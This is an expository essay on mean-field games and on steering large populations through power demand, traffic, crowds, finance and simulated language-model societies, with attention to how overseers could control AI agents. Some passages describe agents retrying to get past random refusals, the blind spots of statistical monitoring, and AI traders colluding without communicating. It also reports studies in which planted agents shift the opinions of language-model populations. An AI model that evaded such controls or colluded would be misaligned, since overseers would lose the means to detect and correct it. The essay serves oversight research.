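Suppose there are a million coin-flippers, and ten of them do something dangerous that adds ten uses to the daily total. Ordinary randomness moves that total by about 500. Even without any other disturbance, the overseer would have to average about 10,000 days, or 27 years, before the extra ten stood out at two standard errors. It would also have to know the expected total almost exactly.

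Random inspection does only slightly better. A check of 0.1% of the agents, the share that was enough to control the pool pumps, has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. With a new sample every day, an inspector would need about ten weeks to have an even chance of checking one of them, and would still have to recognise the danger.

The overseer could instead count the dangerous act itself. If the normal count is zero, ten cases are easy to notice. But this requires knowing in advance which act to count and measuring it wherever it can happen. Steering the average is also a poor defence when one agent can do serious harm, since halving the rate would still leave five cases.

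### Installed rules and trained rules

The electrical schemes work largely because engineers install the local rule. They know which way the devices will respond and roughly how strongly, and they can make the random choices independent and build in overrides. Installing the rule can take considerable work. The researchers in Texas had to fit custom control boards in every home because outsiders can't switch the air conditioner on and off through a smart thermostat.

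An AI agent's rule comes from training, and nobody can read its switching probabilities directly. These probabilities may depend on the wording of the signal or the agent's current task, and they may change when the developer releases a new model. Copies of the same model may also make the same choice at the same time, which would bring back the surges that randomisation prevents.

Feedback can correct for only some of this uncertainty. In the simplified pump example, suppose the operator sets ζ to 0.01 plus 0.8 times the shortfall in the share of pumps running. If the pumps respond as expected, the share reaches the target in one step. If they respond more than 2.25 times as strongly as expected, each overshoot is larger than the last until the switching probabilities reach their limits. If they respond in the opposite direction, a correction that adds up past errors keeps pushing the total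 further from the target.

An overseer could avoid relying on the trained rule by putting a random rule in the software that connects the agent to a service. This software could refuse requests at random when the service is busy. Meyn and colleagues point out that communication networks have long used similar randomised rules to control congestion.

Unlike a pool pump, an AI agent may look for a way around a refusal. If the software refuses half of all requests and every agent keeps trying until it succeeds, each agent sends two requests on average, so traffic doubles and just as many requests eventually get through. The overseer then has to measure how the agents respond to refusals, for example by varying the refusal rate slightly, and repeat the test whenever the agents' models change.

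## Traffic and crowds: tolls, controlled cars and hidden leaders

Traffic and crowds show how steering works on a population that makes its own decisions, since an engineer can't install a switching rule in a driver or a pedestrian as in a water heater. Overseers of road traffic have used tolls and a few cars that drive differently from the rest. Researchers studying crowds have placed people who know the way among those who don't, without identifying them as leaders.

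### Choosing a route

In a mean-field model of routing, a driver's state is the junction she has reached. Road e takes dₑ(xₑ) minutes when its load is xₑ, and it may carry a toll τₑ. If a minute is worth w to the driver, her lowest remaining cost from junction i is

V(i) = min over roads e leaving i of [ w · dₑ(xₑ) + τₑ + V(end of e) ],

with V = 0 at her destination. This is the backward step of the mean-field game, and the forward step adds up the loads that result when drivers take their best roads. In a version with rush hours, the load also depends on the time at which she reaches each road.

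In 2021, Théophile Cabannes, Mathieu Laurière and colleagues solved such a time-dependent model on standard test networks. On the smallest networks, the mean-field solution was already accurate with a few dozen vehicles. On a network based on Sioux Falls, they could handle more than 14,000 vehicles. But they measured accuracy against another model, and real drivers may not choose routes as either model assumes.

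New York's congestion charge provides evidence of how real drivers respond to tolls. Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, reported that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year. The economist Cody Cook and colleagues compared Google Maps data for New York with data for other American cities and estimated that the charge raised average speeds in the zone by about 15% in its first months.

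As with the charge on the fast service, the authority only had to measure use, and Manhattan's geography made that easier. Cars can enter the zone only by a limited number of bridges, tunnels and streets, where cameras and tag readers record them. An overseer of AI agents would need a boundary that agents can't cross without being recorded.

The figures are much weaker evidence about the mean-field model, since any model in which people drive less when driving costs more would predict a fall in traffic. They don't even show how drivers would respond to a higher charge. If 11% of drivers would give up the trip at $9 and the rest would pay almost anything, raising the charge to $15 would have no further effect. If the most that drivers would pay is instead spread evenly between $0 and $82, a $9 charge also removes 11% of them, but a $15 charge removes 18%. (Both examples ignore the drivers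 whom faster roads would attract back.) The charge is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, which should help distinguish these cases.

A flat charge for a whole zone also doesn't test whether drivers choose between roads as the equation describes. Testing that would require forecasting the load on each road before a toll changed and comparing the forecast with the traffic afterwards. The flat charge isn't the marginal-harm charge derived earlier either, because a driver pays the same for driving one block as for circling all day. New York shows that a crude price can shift total traffic in the intended direction, which is useful to an overseer, but it doesn't show that the price is the best one.

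### Why traffic stops for no reason

Heavy traffic can stop and start even when nothing blocks the road. One driver slows slightly, the driver behind reacts a little late and brakes a little harder, and farther back, cars come to a halt. The standstill then travels backwards as cars leave its front and others join its rear. These stop-and-go waves waste fuel, and tolls help only if they thin out the traffic.

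Suppose each driver slows by 5% more than the driver ahead. If one car slows by 1 km/h, the car fifty places back slows by more than 11 km/h. Now suppose every 25th car is controlled and leaves a larger gap, which lets it slow by only 30% as much as the car ahead. The 24 ordinary cars in between multiply the slowdown by about 3.2, and the next controlled car reduces it to slightly less than its original size, so no wave builds up. If only every 50th car were controlled, the slowdown would more than triple from one controlled car to the next.

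Such a car is a planted agent, but the drivers around it don't meet the mean-field condition that agents affect each other only through an aggregate. Laurière (2025) calls this condition anonymity in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*. A single planted car can have so much influence because drivers in a queue react to the car in front, so on a single lane everyone behind the planted car has to adapt to it. If they responded only to the average speed, one car in twenty would have little effect on them.

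### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues tested this on a 260-metre circular track with 21 or 22 cars (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). They told the drivers to imagine rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Earlier experiments by Sugiyama and colleagues had shown that waves appear on such a track without bottlenecks or lane changes. One car could switch to automatic speed control while a person steered.

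In the first run, the controller held a speed set by the researchers and slowed down only when the car ahead was too close. At the right speed, the controlled car covers the same distance as the others without stopping, because the gap in front of it grows when the car ahead speeds up and shrinks when that car brakes. In the second run, a trained driver did the same job by watching the speedometer. In the third, the controller calculated its target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap, so nobody had to measure the traffic from outside.

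Waves appeared in all three runs. According to the review *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave on the ring became stable after about 90 seconds, so the controlled car had to break up an established wave. The table compares the first period in which a wave was present with the best period under control.

| Run | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Heavy braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
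| Automatic, speed set from outside | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Automatic, speed estimated by the car | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

The effect depended on the controlled car's speed. In the first run, 6.5 metres per second weakened the wave and 7.5 nearly removed it. At 8.0, the car was faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up with the car ahead and braking, and the wave returned. The wave faded when the researchers went back to 7.5 and reappeared when the human driver took over again. Smooth traffic was not a stable state for these drivers, so the control had to continue.

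The headline savings are probably too high, because they compare the best controlled period with the first wave. In the first run, the cars used 24.6 litres per 100 km during that wave, 14.1 at best under control, and 17.4 after control ended. The saving is 42.5% relative to the first wave but 19% relative to the period after control ended. Throughput was also slightly higher in that last period than in the best controlled period. The last period includes time before the wave had grown back, so using it as the baseline understates the saving, but drivers may also have sped up as they got used to the track. The second run is stronger evidence of fuel savings, because the saving is 21% or 22% whichever uncontrolled period is the baseline.

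### A hundred cars on a motorway

Drivers on a real motorway can change lanes, and nobody has told them to close gaps. In November 2022, CIRCLES, a consortium of universities and carmakers, sent 100 controlled cars into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller with two levels.

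A central speed planner estimated traffic speeds along the road and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. It used commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes and roughly half a mile of road. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 3 km in three minutes, so a traffic wave shown in the data could already have moved. The planner corrected for the delay and added the reports that the controlled cars sent every second.

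A second controller in each car combined the target with what the car could sense. In 97 of the 100 cars, it electronically pressed the buttons of the ordinary cruise control to change the car's maximum speed and following distance. The manufacturer's safety system still controlled the actual driving. The second controller could request a speed at most 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's recent speed, and never above 73 mph.

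The team had trained this controller by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward favoured low fuel use by the controlled car and those behind it, and penalised gaps that were too short or too long. Without the penalty on long gaps, the controlled car could have saved the most fuel by stopping. In a simulation of congested traffic where 4% of cars were controlled, fuel economy rose by 9.1%. However, the version that did best in congestion cut speeds by more than a quarter on a clear road, so the team used a different one above 60 mph.

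The organisers hired more than 150 drivers and split the cars between two overlapping routes, because a single loop would probably have caused a queue at one of the exits. To measure the effect, 276 cameras on roadside poles recorded every vehicle on about four miles of road. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* presents the test as a roadmap for other large experiments in live traffic.

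The controllers were active only 38% of the time on Wednesday 16 November and 78% of the time on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers being more comfortable with the automation and to more reliable communication with the cars. A car with an inactive controller passes waves on like any other car. In the example with one controlled car in every 25, 38% activity would leave one active car in 66, and a dip would grow about sevenfold between active cars. At 78% activity, it would grow by about a third.

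Lee and colleagues did not expect so few cars to remove every wave, and some waves remained. The evidence that the cars helped comes mostly from individual episodes. On the Wednesday, two active cars weakened a wave, it grew as four inactive cars drove through it, and several active cars then weakened it again. A stretch of unusually high fuel use that morning coincided with a group of inactive cars, and nothing as large appeared on the Thursday. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct result from the same week of tests. A single car with a different controller, in one of the road's four lanes, reduced swings in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles.

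None of this gives a reliable figure for the whole fleet's effect, because traffic differs from day to day and drivers may have switched the controller off in just the conditions that produce waves. When the team analysed the trained controllers, it found signs of smoothing on several measures, but warned that further work on the data could change this conclusion. A better test would switch all the controllers on and off at random times over many mornings. The camera system has kept running. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of its data from 2024 and more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories to study how much smoothing could reduce emissions. It does not measure the effect of the hundred cars in 2022.

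### Crowds that look ahead

Pedestrians can walk around one another, so a model of a crowd has to describe movement in two dimensions. In 2002, Roger Hughes treated the crowd as a fluid whose particles want to reach an exit. If ρ is the density of people and v(ρ) the walking speed at that density, his equations are

∂ρ/∂t = div( ρ v(ρ)² ∇φ ), with |∇φ| = 1/v(ρ).

Here φ is the time it would take to reach the exit if the density everywhere stayed as it is now. Everyone walks in the direction in which φ falls fastest. Pedestrians in Hughes's model therefore respond to where the crowd is now without anticipating where it will move.

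In 2011, Aimé Lachapelle and Marie-Therese Wolfram replaced this rule with a mean-field game. Their pedestrians optimise the whole walk, and moving takes more effort where the crowd is dense. They can also dislike being near members of another group, for example when two streams meet in a corridor. Each pedestrian forecasts the density along her route, and in equilibrium the forecast is correct.

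Suppose 100 people leave a room with two doors, 10 and 30 seconds away, and each door lets two people through per second. Both doors are clear at first, so Hughes's pedestrians start towards the near one and change their minds only when it becomes crowded. If they all used the near door, the last would get out after 60 seconds. If pedestrians foresee the queue, they split up from the start. With 70 at the near door and 30 at the far one, both queues clear after 45 seconds.

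Strangers in a crowd may be able to forecast its density a few seconds ahead, though forecasting it for minutes seems implausible. In experiments published in 2019, Alexandre Nicolas and colleagues moved a cylinder through a standing crowd of three to six people per square metre. A cylinder pushed through sand or other grains drives them forward, but the people moved mostly sideways and started well before it reached them. They responded in much the same way when a person moved through the crowd instead.

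Thibault Bonnemain and colleagues compared a mean-field game with these experiments in 2023. People who step aside move into a denser, less comfortable part of the crowd. Models in which pedestrians respond only to the next collision typically failed to reproduce this movement, because the simulated pedestrians have no reason to move towards higher density. In the mean-field game, a person accepts a short squeeze because the intruder will soon pass and leave free space behind it. The model reproduced the sideways movement and the main features of the density around the intruder.

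This is good evidence that anticipation matters, and the model needed very few adjustable parameters. Its behaviour depends mainly on the intruder's width and speed relative to the distance and speed at which the crowd adjusts. The situation also suited the method unusually well. Everyone could see the same intruder, had only a few possible moves and needed to look only a few seconds ahead, and overhead cameras measured the density directly. Nobody was trying to steer the crowd, so the comparison of movement patterns supports the model's description of people but doesn't test a way of steering them.

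### Hidden leaders

People in a crowd who don't know the way out tend to follow others, and an overseer can use this to guide them. Giacomo Albi, Mattia Bongini, Emiliano Cristiani and Dante Kalise studied this in 2016 with a model of people leaving an unfamiliar place where they can't see far. Until a person sees an exit, she explores partly at random but also tends to walk in the same direction as her neighbours, while keeping some distance from them. Once she sees the exit, she heads for it.

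The leaders know where the exits are, but the others don't recognise them as leaders. People follow them only by copying the direction of whoever is nearby. For a large crowd, the model replaces the followers with a density but tracks each leader separately, since the leaders are too few to average. The planner then searches for the leaders' best paths. A leader who walks straight to the exit can get too far ahead and lose her followers, or bring everybody to the same door at once and create a jam, so the direct route isn't always best.

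In the simulations, a few leaders could guide a much larger crowd. The team also ran an experiment with people in a building to see whether the approach was feasible. The experiment supported the idea that people follow others who seem to know where they are going, but it was too small to show how many leaders a real evacuation would need.

In larger experiments published in 2009, John Dyer and colleagues asked groups of up to 200 people to walk around a hall without talking and to stay close to someone else. A few people in each group knew a target location, and about 5% of the group was enough to lead the rest to it. Many followers didn't realise that anybody was leading them.

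These followers had no reason to go anywhere else, and the rules required them to stay together and silent. People who already preferred another exit would be harder to lead. If they could talk, one person asking where the group was going might expose the leaders or make them more effective, depending on whether the crowd trusted them. AI agents usually have their own tasks and can often exchange messages, so they resemble the volunteers in the hall only when they don't know what to do and look to others for guidance.

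### How many bots to add

In these cases, planting about one agent in twenty had a large effect, but that share isn't a general rule. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, *PNAS*, 2026) uses theory and simulation, without human subjects, to calculate how the necessary share depends on what the others stand to gain.

Each member of a network repeatedly plays with k neighbours and can cooperate or defect. A member who cooperates loses c and gives the neighbour b. From time to time, a member copies one of its neighbours, and is more likely to copy those who earn more. Without bots, cooperation does well in the long run only if b is greater than kc. For example, if everybody has four neighbours, b is 7 and c is 2, cooperation fails because kc is 8.

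The designer now replaces a random share p of the members with bots that cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Members interact with the bots but don't copy them. Cooperation becomes the more common choice among the remaining members once p exceeds

p* = (kc/b − 1) / (k − 1).

In the example, the minimum is 1/21, or just under 5%. It rises to one third if the cost increases from 2 to 3.5. Even bots that do nothing can help, because they separate cooperators from some of the defectors who would exploit them. In the example, though, one member in six would have to be such a bot.

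More bots help only up to a point. With 800 members and the strength of imitation that Fu and colleagues use in their main simulations, their formula gives approximately these long-run levels of cooperation among the ordinary members:

| Share of bots | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 42% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 41% | 78% |
| 70% | 67% |

Cooperation peaks when bots make up about 41% of the population. Beyond that, they break up the groups in which cooperators support each other and leave defectors with fewer cooperators to copy. (The formula becomes less accurate once bots are in the majority.) An overseer would probably stop well before the peak, because raising the share of bots from zero to 20% increases cooperation by 27 percentage points, while going from 20% to 41% adds only 9.

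The result assumes that payoffs only weakly influence whom members copy. In further simulations, Fu and colleagues let language models control the bots on less regular networks and again found a minimum and a best share. But the other members still followed a fixed imitation rule, so the simulations don't test how a population of language models would react.

With the same costs and benefits, the minimum share of bots rises from about 5% when each participant has four neighbours to 25% when each has twenty. On the ring, a driver effectively had one neighbour, the car in front, and couldn't choose another. An AI agent on an open platform may deal with hundreds of others and could stop dealing with the bots if they gave it worse terms. An overseer would then need many more planted agents, or rules that limit whom each agent can deal with.

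## Finance: banks, traders and regulators

Banks and traders often react to an aggregate, such as a market price or the general level of reserves. Finance therefore comes closer to the assumptions of a mean-field model than a single lane of traffic, where drivers react mainly to the car ahead. Financial regulators can also influence a whole population with tools such as fees, penalties and published data.

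### Banks that lend to each other

Lending between banks can protect each of them and still leave them exposed to failing together, as Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013) showed in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*. Let Xᵢ be the logarithm of bank i's cash reserves and X̄ the average over all banks. Reserves change according to

dXᵢ = [a(X̄ − Xᵢ) + uᵢ] dt + σ[√(1 − ρ²) dWᵢ + ρ dW₀].

Ordinary lending between banks pulls each one towards the average at rate a. The bank also chooses uᵢ, the rate at which it borrows from a central bank (or lends to it, if uᵢ is negative). The remaining terms are random gains and losses, where Wᵢ is the bank's own luck and W₀ is a common shock. Each bank minimises the expected total over time of

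½u² − q·u(X̄ − X) + ½ε(X̄ − X)²,

plus a similar penalty at the end for being far from the average. The ½u² term makes large transactions expensive, and the ε term penalises distance from the average. The middle term rewards a bank for borrowing when its reserves are low and lending when they are high. The regulator sets q, and a higher q means lower fees. In equilibrium, a bank borrows in proportion to its shortfall, so it needs to know only its own reserves and the average, which the central bank has to publish.

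Carmona and colleagues simulated ten banks that fail if their reserves fall to about half the starting level. Each bank had a 48% chance of failing without lending, but with strong lending usually none failed. Lending only moves money between banks, so it doesn't change their average reserves. That average still had about a 3% chance of reaching the failure level, in which case almost all the banks failed together. Without lending, the chance of all ten failing would have been below 0.1%.

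If the random shocks to the banks' reserves are independent, the chance that the average reserve reaches the failure level is almost zero with a hundred banks. If a common shock accounts for a quarter of the variance in each bank's reserves (ρ = 0.5), the chance is 22% for ten banks and 17% for a hundred, and it never falls below 16%, however many banks there are.

The regulator's fee doesn't make a collective failure less likely. Over a long horizon with many banks, the solution gives an effective lending rate of √(a² + 2aq + ε). With a = 1 and ε = 2, raising q from 0 to 1 increases this rate from 1.73 to 2.24. This brings a typical bank about 12% closer to the average but doesn't change the average itself. A regulator that counted only individual failures would think the system had become safer. To reduce the risk of collective failure, it would have to bring in reserves from outside or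 reduce the banks' exposure to the same shock.

In a later review, *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory*, Carmona (2020) calls this model very naive, partly because borrowers never have to repay their debts. A later version makes them repay after a fixed time. The original model also treats all banks as equally important, and failed banks keep borrowing and lending.

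### Traders who sell at the same time

Cardaliaguet and Lehalle (2016), in *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding*, consider traders who each have a large order to complete by a deadline, such as the end of the week. What connects them is the price S, which follows

dS = αμ dt + σ dW,

where μ is the crowd's average trading rate (negative when it is selling) and α is the strength of its effect on the price. A trader who waits may get a lower price, while one who hurries pays extra for trading fast. If E(t) is the average number of shares still to sell, a trader with q shares left should trade at the rate

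ν = E′(t) + h(t)·(E(t) − q)/(2κ).

Here κ measures the cost of trading fast, and h(t) measures urgency, which depends on the deadline and the trader's dislike of risk. The E′(t) term makes the trader follow the crowd, and the other term makes the trader sell faster when holding more than the average. Even a trader with nothing to sell may gain by selling early alongside the crowd and buying back later at a lower price.

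The sellers race because each wants to sell before the others do. With Cardaliaguet and Lehalle's standard settings, and counting their time units as days, the crowd sells half its shares in about half a day. It would take about a full day if its selling didn't move the price. Racing doesn't get the sellers better prices as a group, because the total loss from pushing the price down depends on how many shares they sell, not on how quickly.

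The externality charge derived earlier also applies here, although Cardaliaguet and Lehalle don't model a regulator. Selling one more share lowers the price of the shares the others still hold, so the charge is αE(t) per share. It starts high, falls towards zero as the crowd finishes, and slows the selling to the pace that would be best if the price didn't react. This calculation counts only the sellers' interests, not the buyers'. To set the charge, a regulator would need to know how much the crowd still has to sell, which traders usually try to hide.

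The traders also need an estimate of the crowd. In the model, each trader measures the day's net flow with some error and mixes it into an earlier estimate, much as in fictitious play. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle prove that if the price impact α is small enough, the estimates end up close to the equilibrium, with an error at most proportional to the largest measurement error. The traders don't need to know one another's positions or even that they are playing a game. This resembles real practice, where investment banks such as JP Morgan and Barclays send their clients regular reports on market flows.

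Wrong estimates of the crowd's selling become partly true because traders act on them. Suppose traders sell 50 more shares for every 100 extra sales they expect. If they all overestimate the crowd's selling by 100 every day, they sell 50 more because of the error, then 25 more because of those 50, and so on, until actual sales are 100 too high. If they sold 100 or more extra shares for every 100 extra sales they expected, sales would never settle, which is why the proof needs a small price impact. Errors that differ randomly between traders mostly cancel in the total, but an error in a report that everybody reads does not.

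Traders may also disagree about where the price is going. Casgrain and Jaimungal (2018), in *Mean-Field Games with Differing Beliefs for Algorithmic Trading*, divide them into groups with different beliefs about a market whose true state they cannot see. In equilibrium, the groups' trading rates depend on their average holdings and on a separate term that reflects their beliefs and price expectations. An overseer who knew every holding would therefore still need to know the groups' beliefs to predict their trading.

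### Depositors who can leave at any time

In a bank run, a depositor's only decision is when to withdraw. Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2016) call this kind of problem a game of timing in *Mean field games of timing and models for bank runs*. In their model, the bank pays more interest than depositors could safely earn elsewhere, so depositors want to stay as long as their money is safe. To repay those who leave early, the bank borrows up to the amount its investments would raise in a quick sale. If that limit is 80 and the bank owes 100, the depositors who withdraw the first 80 get all their money and the rest get nothing.

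When everyone can see what the investments are worth, the only equilibrium is for all depositors to run as soon as the amount a quick sale would raise falls to what the bank owes. If a quick sale raises 70% of the investments' value, a bank that owes 100 faces a run when its investments are still worth about 143. The bank is far from insolvent at that point, and every depositor is paid in full. Carmona's review calls this outcome highly unrealistic. In a more realistic version, each depositor has only a noisy private signal of the bank's health.

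Economists have known since the work of Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig in 1983 that a bank can have both a good equilibrium and a bad one. A model by Marcel Nutz, which Carmona and colleagues describe, makes it easy to see why. Suppose the bank pays 5 percentage points of extra interest, and a depositor leaves when she puts its yearly risk of failure above 5%. Her estimate, in per cent, is

y + z + 6m,

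where y is a danger that everybody sees, z is her private worry and m is the share of depositors who have already left. The private worries are spread evenly between 0 and 4.

While y is between 0 and 1, nobody leaving is an equilibrium, because even the most worried depositor puts the risk at 5% or less. Everybody leaving is also an equilibrium, because even the calmest depositor would then put the risk at 6% or more. If y rises slowly from 0, the run can come at any moment until y reaches 1. At that level of pressure, called the tipping point, the population has to jump from the stable state where nobody leaves to the one where everybody does.

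Deposit insurance or emergency lending could make each withdrawal less alarming to the remaining depositors. If this reduced the 6 in the formula to 2, there would be only one equilibrium, and withdrawals would grow gradually. At y = 1.5, for instance, a quarter of the depositors would leave. Reducing it to 5 would not rule out a sudden run, which remains possible until the number falls below 4, the spread of the private worries. Differences in how worried depositors are therefore protect the bank, because if they all had the same worry, even a slight tendency to follow one another could produce a run.

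Carmona and colleagues also prove more generally that, under suitable conditions, a game of timing has an earliest and a latest equilibrium, and any others fall between them. The main condition is that waiting always becomes less attractive when others leave earlier. Their own bank-run model appears to violate this condition. If many depositors left yesterday, less money remains today, but fewer withdrawals are still to come, so a depositor may lose less by waiting until tomorrow than if the others had stayed. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many equilibria the bank-run model has.

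### Penalties designed for a whole market

In a market for renewable energy certificates, an electricity supplier receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour of clean power it generates. At the end of the year, it must hand in a required number and pay a penalty for each one it lacks. Suppliers can trade certificates, which links them through the price. *A Mean-Field Game Approach to Equilibrium Pricing* (2020) proves that such a market has one equilibrium, where the price is the penalty multiplied by a weighted average of the suppliers' chances of falling short. With a $100 penalty and equal trading costs, a certificate costs $50 if half the suppliers have an 80% chance of falling short and the other half have a 20% chance.

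Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Principal-Agent Mean Field Games*, add a regulator that designs the penalty. They train one neural network to find the firms' equilibrium under a given penalty and another to predict how well each penalty serves the regulator. Firms can rent generating capacity, build their own or buy certificates. The regulator also makes a fixed payment that keeps the firms' average cost at zero, so in effect it maximises the average number of certificates minus six times the firms' costs of obtaining them.

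With a single threshold at 0.9 certificates, the best penalty was about 0.205 per missing certificate. Campbell and colleagues then allowed ten thresholds between 0.8 and 1.16. The penalty is then steepest for firms with fewer than 0.8 certificates, at about 0.21 per missing certificate. It is still about 0.13 for firms just below 1.04 and almost zero above that. The table shows how this penalty affects the two types of firm.

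| | Type 1 (25% of firms) | Type 2 (75% of firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Average certificates at the start | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Expected at the end if firms do nothing extra | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Median at the end under the penalty | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Lowest tenth of firms end below | 0.79 | 0.70 |

A much simpler rule does as well as the ten-threshold penalty. *Principal agent mean field games in Renewable Energy Certificate (REC) markets* (Firoozi, Shrivats and Jaimungal, 2021), a preliminary work, finds that the best penalty changes by the same amount with each certificate, more like a tax or rebate than a fine for missing a target. In Campbell and colleagues' example, this means paying firms one sixth of a unit per certificate, since that is what a certificate is worth to the regulator relative to the firms' costs. The average then rises from 0.725 to about 0.90, and the regulator's score is about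 0.81 under either rule. With the simpler rule, the regulator doesn't need to set a threshold or forecast which firms will miss it.

*Mean Field Models to Regulate Carbon Emissions in Electricity Production* (2021) compares competing electricity producers with producers that follow a common plan to minimise their average cost. The competitors pollute more at every carbon tax level. But when the penalty for failing to meet demand is low, the cooperating producers behave like a monopoly and leave customers short of power, because scarcity raises the price. Mean-field control finds the best plan for the agents in the model, but that plan may be bad for everyone else. An overseer has to include outsiders in the objective or, as in this paper, raise the penalty for harming them.

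### Market data and AI traders

These models have had little testing against real markets. The carbon study takes its producers' costs and output from US energy statistics, but Campbell and colleagues chose their firms' characteristics for illustration. The interbank, trade-crowding and bank-run papers derive behaviour from assumptions without fitting it to data. Carmona cites evidence from high-frequency markets that traders' holdings fluctuate randomly, as one of the models in his review assumes. Charles-Albert Lehalle and Charafeddine Mouzouni extended the trade-crowding model to portfolios and used 2014 data on 176 US stocks to study how large order flows affect correlations between the stocks. Their results support one consequence of the model, but they didn't test whether a fee or a penalty would change trading as predicted.

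Research on AI traders suggests that their mistakes may matter as much as their incentives. According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Dou and colleagues (2025) found that simulated traders trained by reinforcement learning earned collusive profits without communicating. The traders reacted too weakly to their information, which made prices less informative and the market less liquid. Sometimes the threat of punishment kept them from competing, but only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large. In other cases the profits came from a bias that all the traders had learned, and this happened even in efficient markets.

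Punishment is hard to sustain in a mean-field population, because nobody notices what one negligible trader does. Shared biases don't have this limit. (Evidence on language models comes mostly from price-setting: two patient agents settled 22% above the competitive price in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), while in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) only four of nine training runs produced an agent that enforced high prices.)

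The survey also warns that agents running the same underlying model may make the same errors. In the trade-crowding example, such errors would not cancel out, and the traders' reactions to one another would add to them. A regulator could not see this risk in any single firm's trades and would have to know which firms use the same model.

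## Do populations of language-model agents follow mean-field laws?

The models described so far mostly assume what agents want and derive their behaviour from that. With language models, researchers can measure behaviour directly by putting an agent in the same situation hundreds of times and counting how often it picks each option. They can then check whether these measurements predict how a population changes. For the simple choices tested so far they often do, but measurements for one question may not apply to another.

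### Conformity and bias

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated populations of 50 agents, each supporting one of two opposing opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent saw no arguments and had no record of its earlier choice. The researchers tested nine models, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opinions that ranged from immigration policy to cats versus dogs.

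Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that m is 1 if everyone supports A and −1 if everyone supports B. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent chose A followed the same S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here β is conformity, or how sharply the agent responds to the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. The bias h is positive if the agent prefers A, and the agent is undecided only when B leads by exactly h. For example, with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 8% of the time when 90% of them support B. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in the theory that grew out of Pierre Weiss's work.

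### When a population stays against its own bias

In a large population, the average response to a lead of m is a new lead of 2P(m) − 1, so a steady state has to satisfy

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Suppose β = 2, h = 0.2 and all agents start on B. As the formula is applied repeatedly, m goes from −1 to −0.92, then −0.89, and settles at −0.87. About 94% of the agents still support B, even though all of them are biased towards A. With a bias of h = 0.3, m goes from −1 to −0.89, −0.82 and −0.78, and keeps rising until nearly all the agents support A.

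To find the bias at which the change happens, consider a small disturbance. A steady state is stable if a small shift in m produces a response smaller than the shift, which means that the slope of the right-hand side, β(1 − m²), is below 1. The state on B disappears when this slope reaches 1, at m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this value into the steady-state equation gives the largest bias that a majority can hold down:

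h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. If β is 1 or less, there is only one steady state and the population always returns to it.

Below the limit, the outcome depends on the starting point, as in the earlier example of agents that imitate each other. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the population ends up on B if more than about 71.5% of the agents start there, and on A otherwise.

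De Marzo and colleagues tested the limit on 20 pairs of opinions for each model, starting 95% of the agents on the side they were biased against. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the population stayed on that side from those where it returned to the side it favored. The contrary state was stable for more than 60% of all pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

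These shares probably overstate the danger for agents doing real work, because the agents tested had only the list of opinions to go on. The shares also depend on the prompt. The curve kept its shape under five wordings, but β and h changed enough that a pair could be stable under one wording and not under another. The paper calls the contrary states "misaligned", but this only means that they differ from what the same agents choose when they start evenly split.

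### Planted agents and tipping points

De Marzo and colleagues then added planted agents that never changed their opinion. In one test, 50 Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification", which they preferred, and "biological sex classification". When 35 planted agents supported the second option, the population moved to it and stayed there after the planted agents left. In another test, on renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the population went back to renewable energy after the team removed the planted agents, even when there had been 225 of them.

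The two pairs differ in whether a second stable state exists. For the first pair, conformity was strong enough relative to the bias to sustain a majority on either side. No agent remembered the planted agents, but each still saw the majority that the planted agents had created. For the second pair, the bias was above the limit, so the population could stay on the other side only while the pressure lasted.

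The same equation gives the number of planted agents needed, since ordinary agents respond to the lead in the combined group. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, it takes about 20 planted agents to move 50 ordinary ones from A, which they prefer, to B. Moving them back takes only two or three because their bias toward A now helps, so an overseer could undo the change with far fewer agents. Without this bias, about ten planted agents would be enough in either direction.

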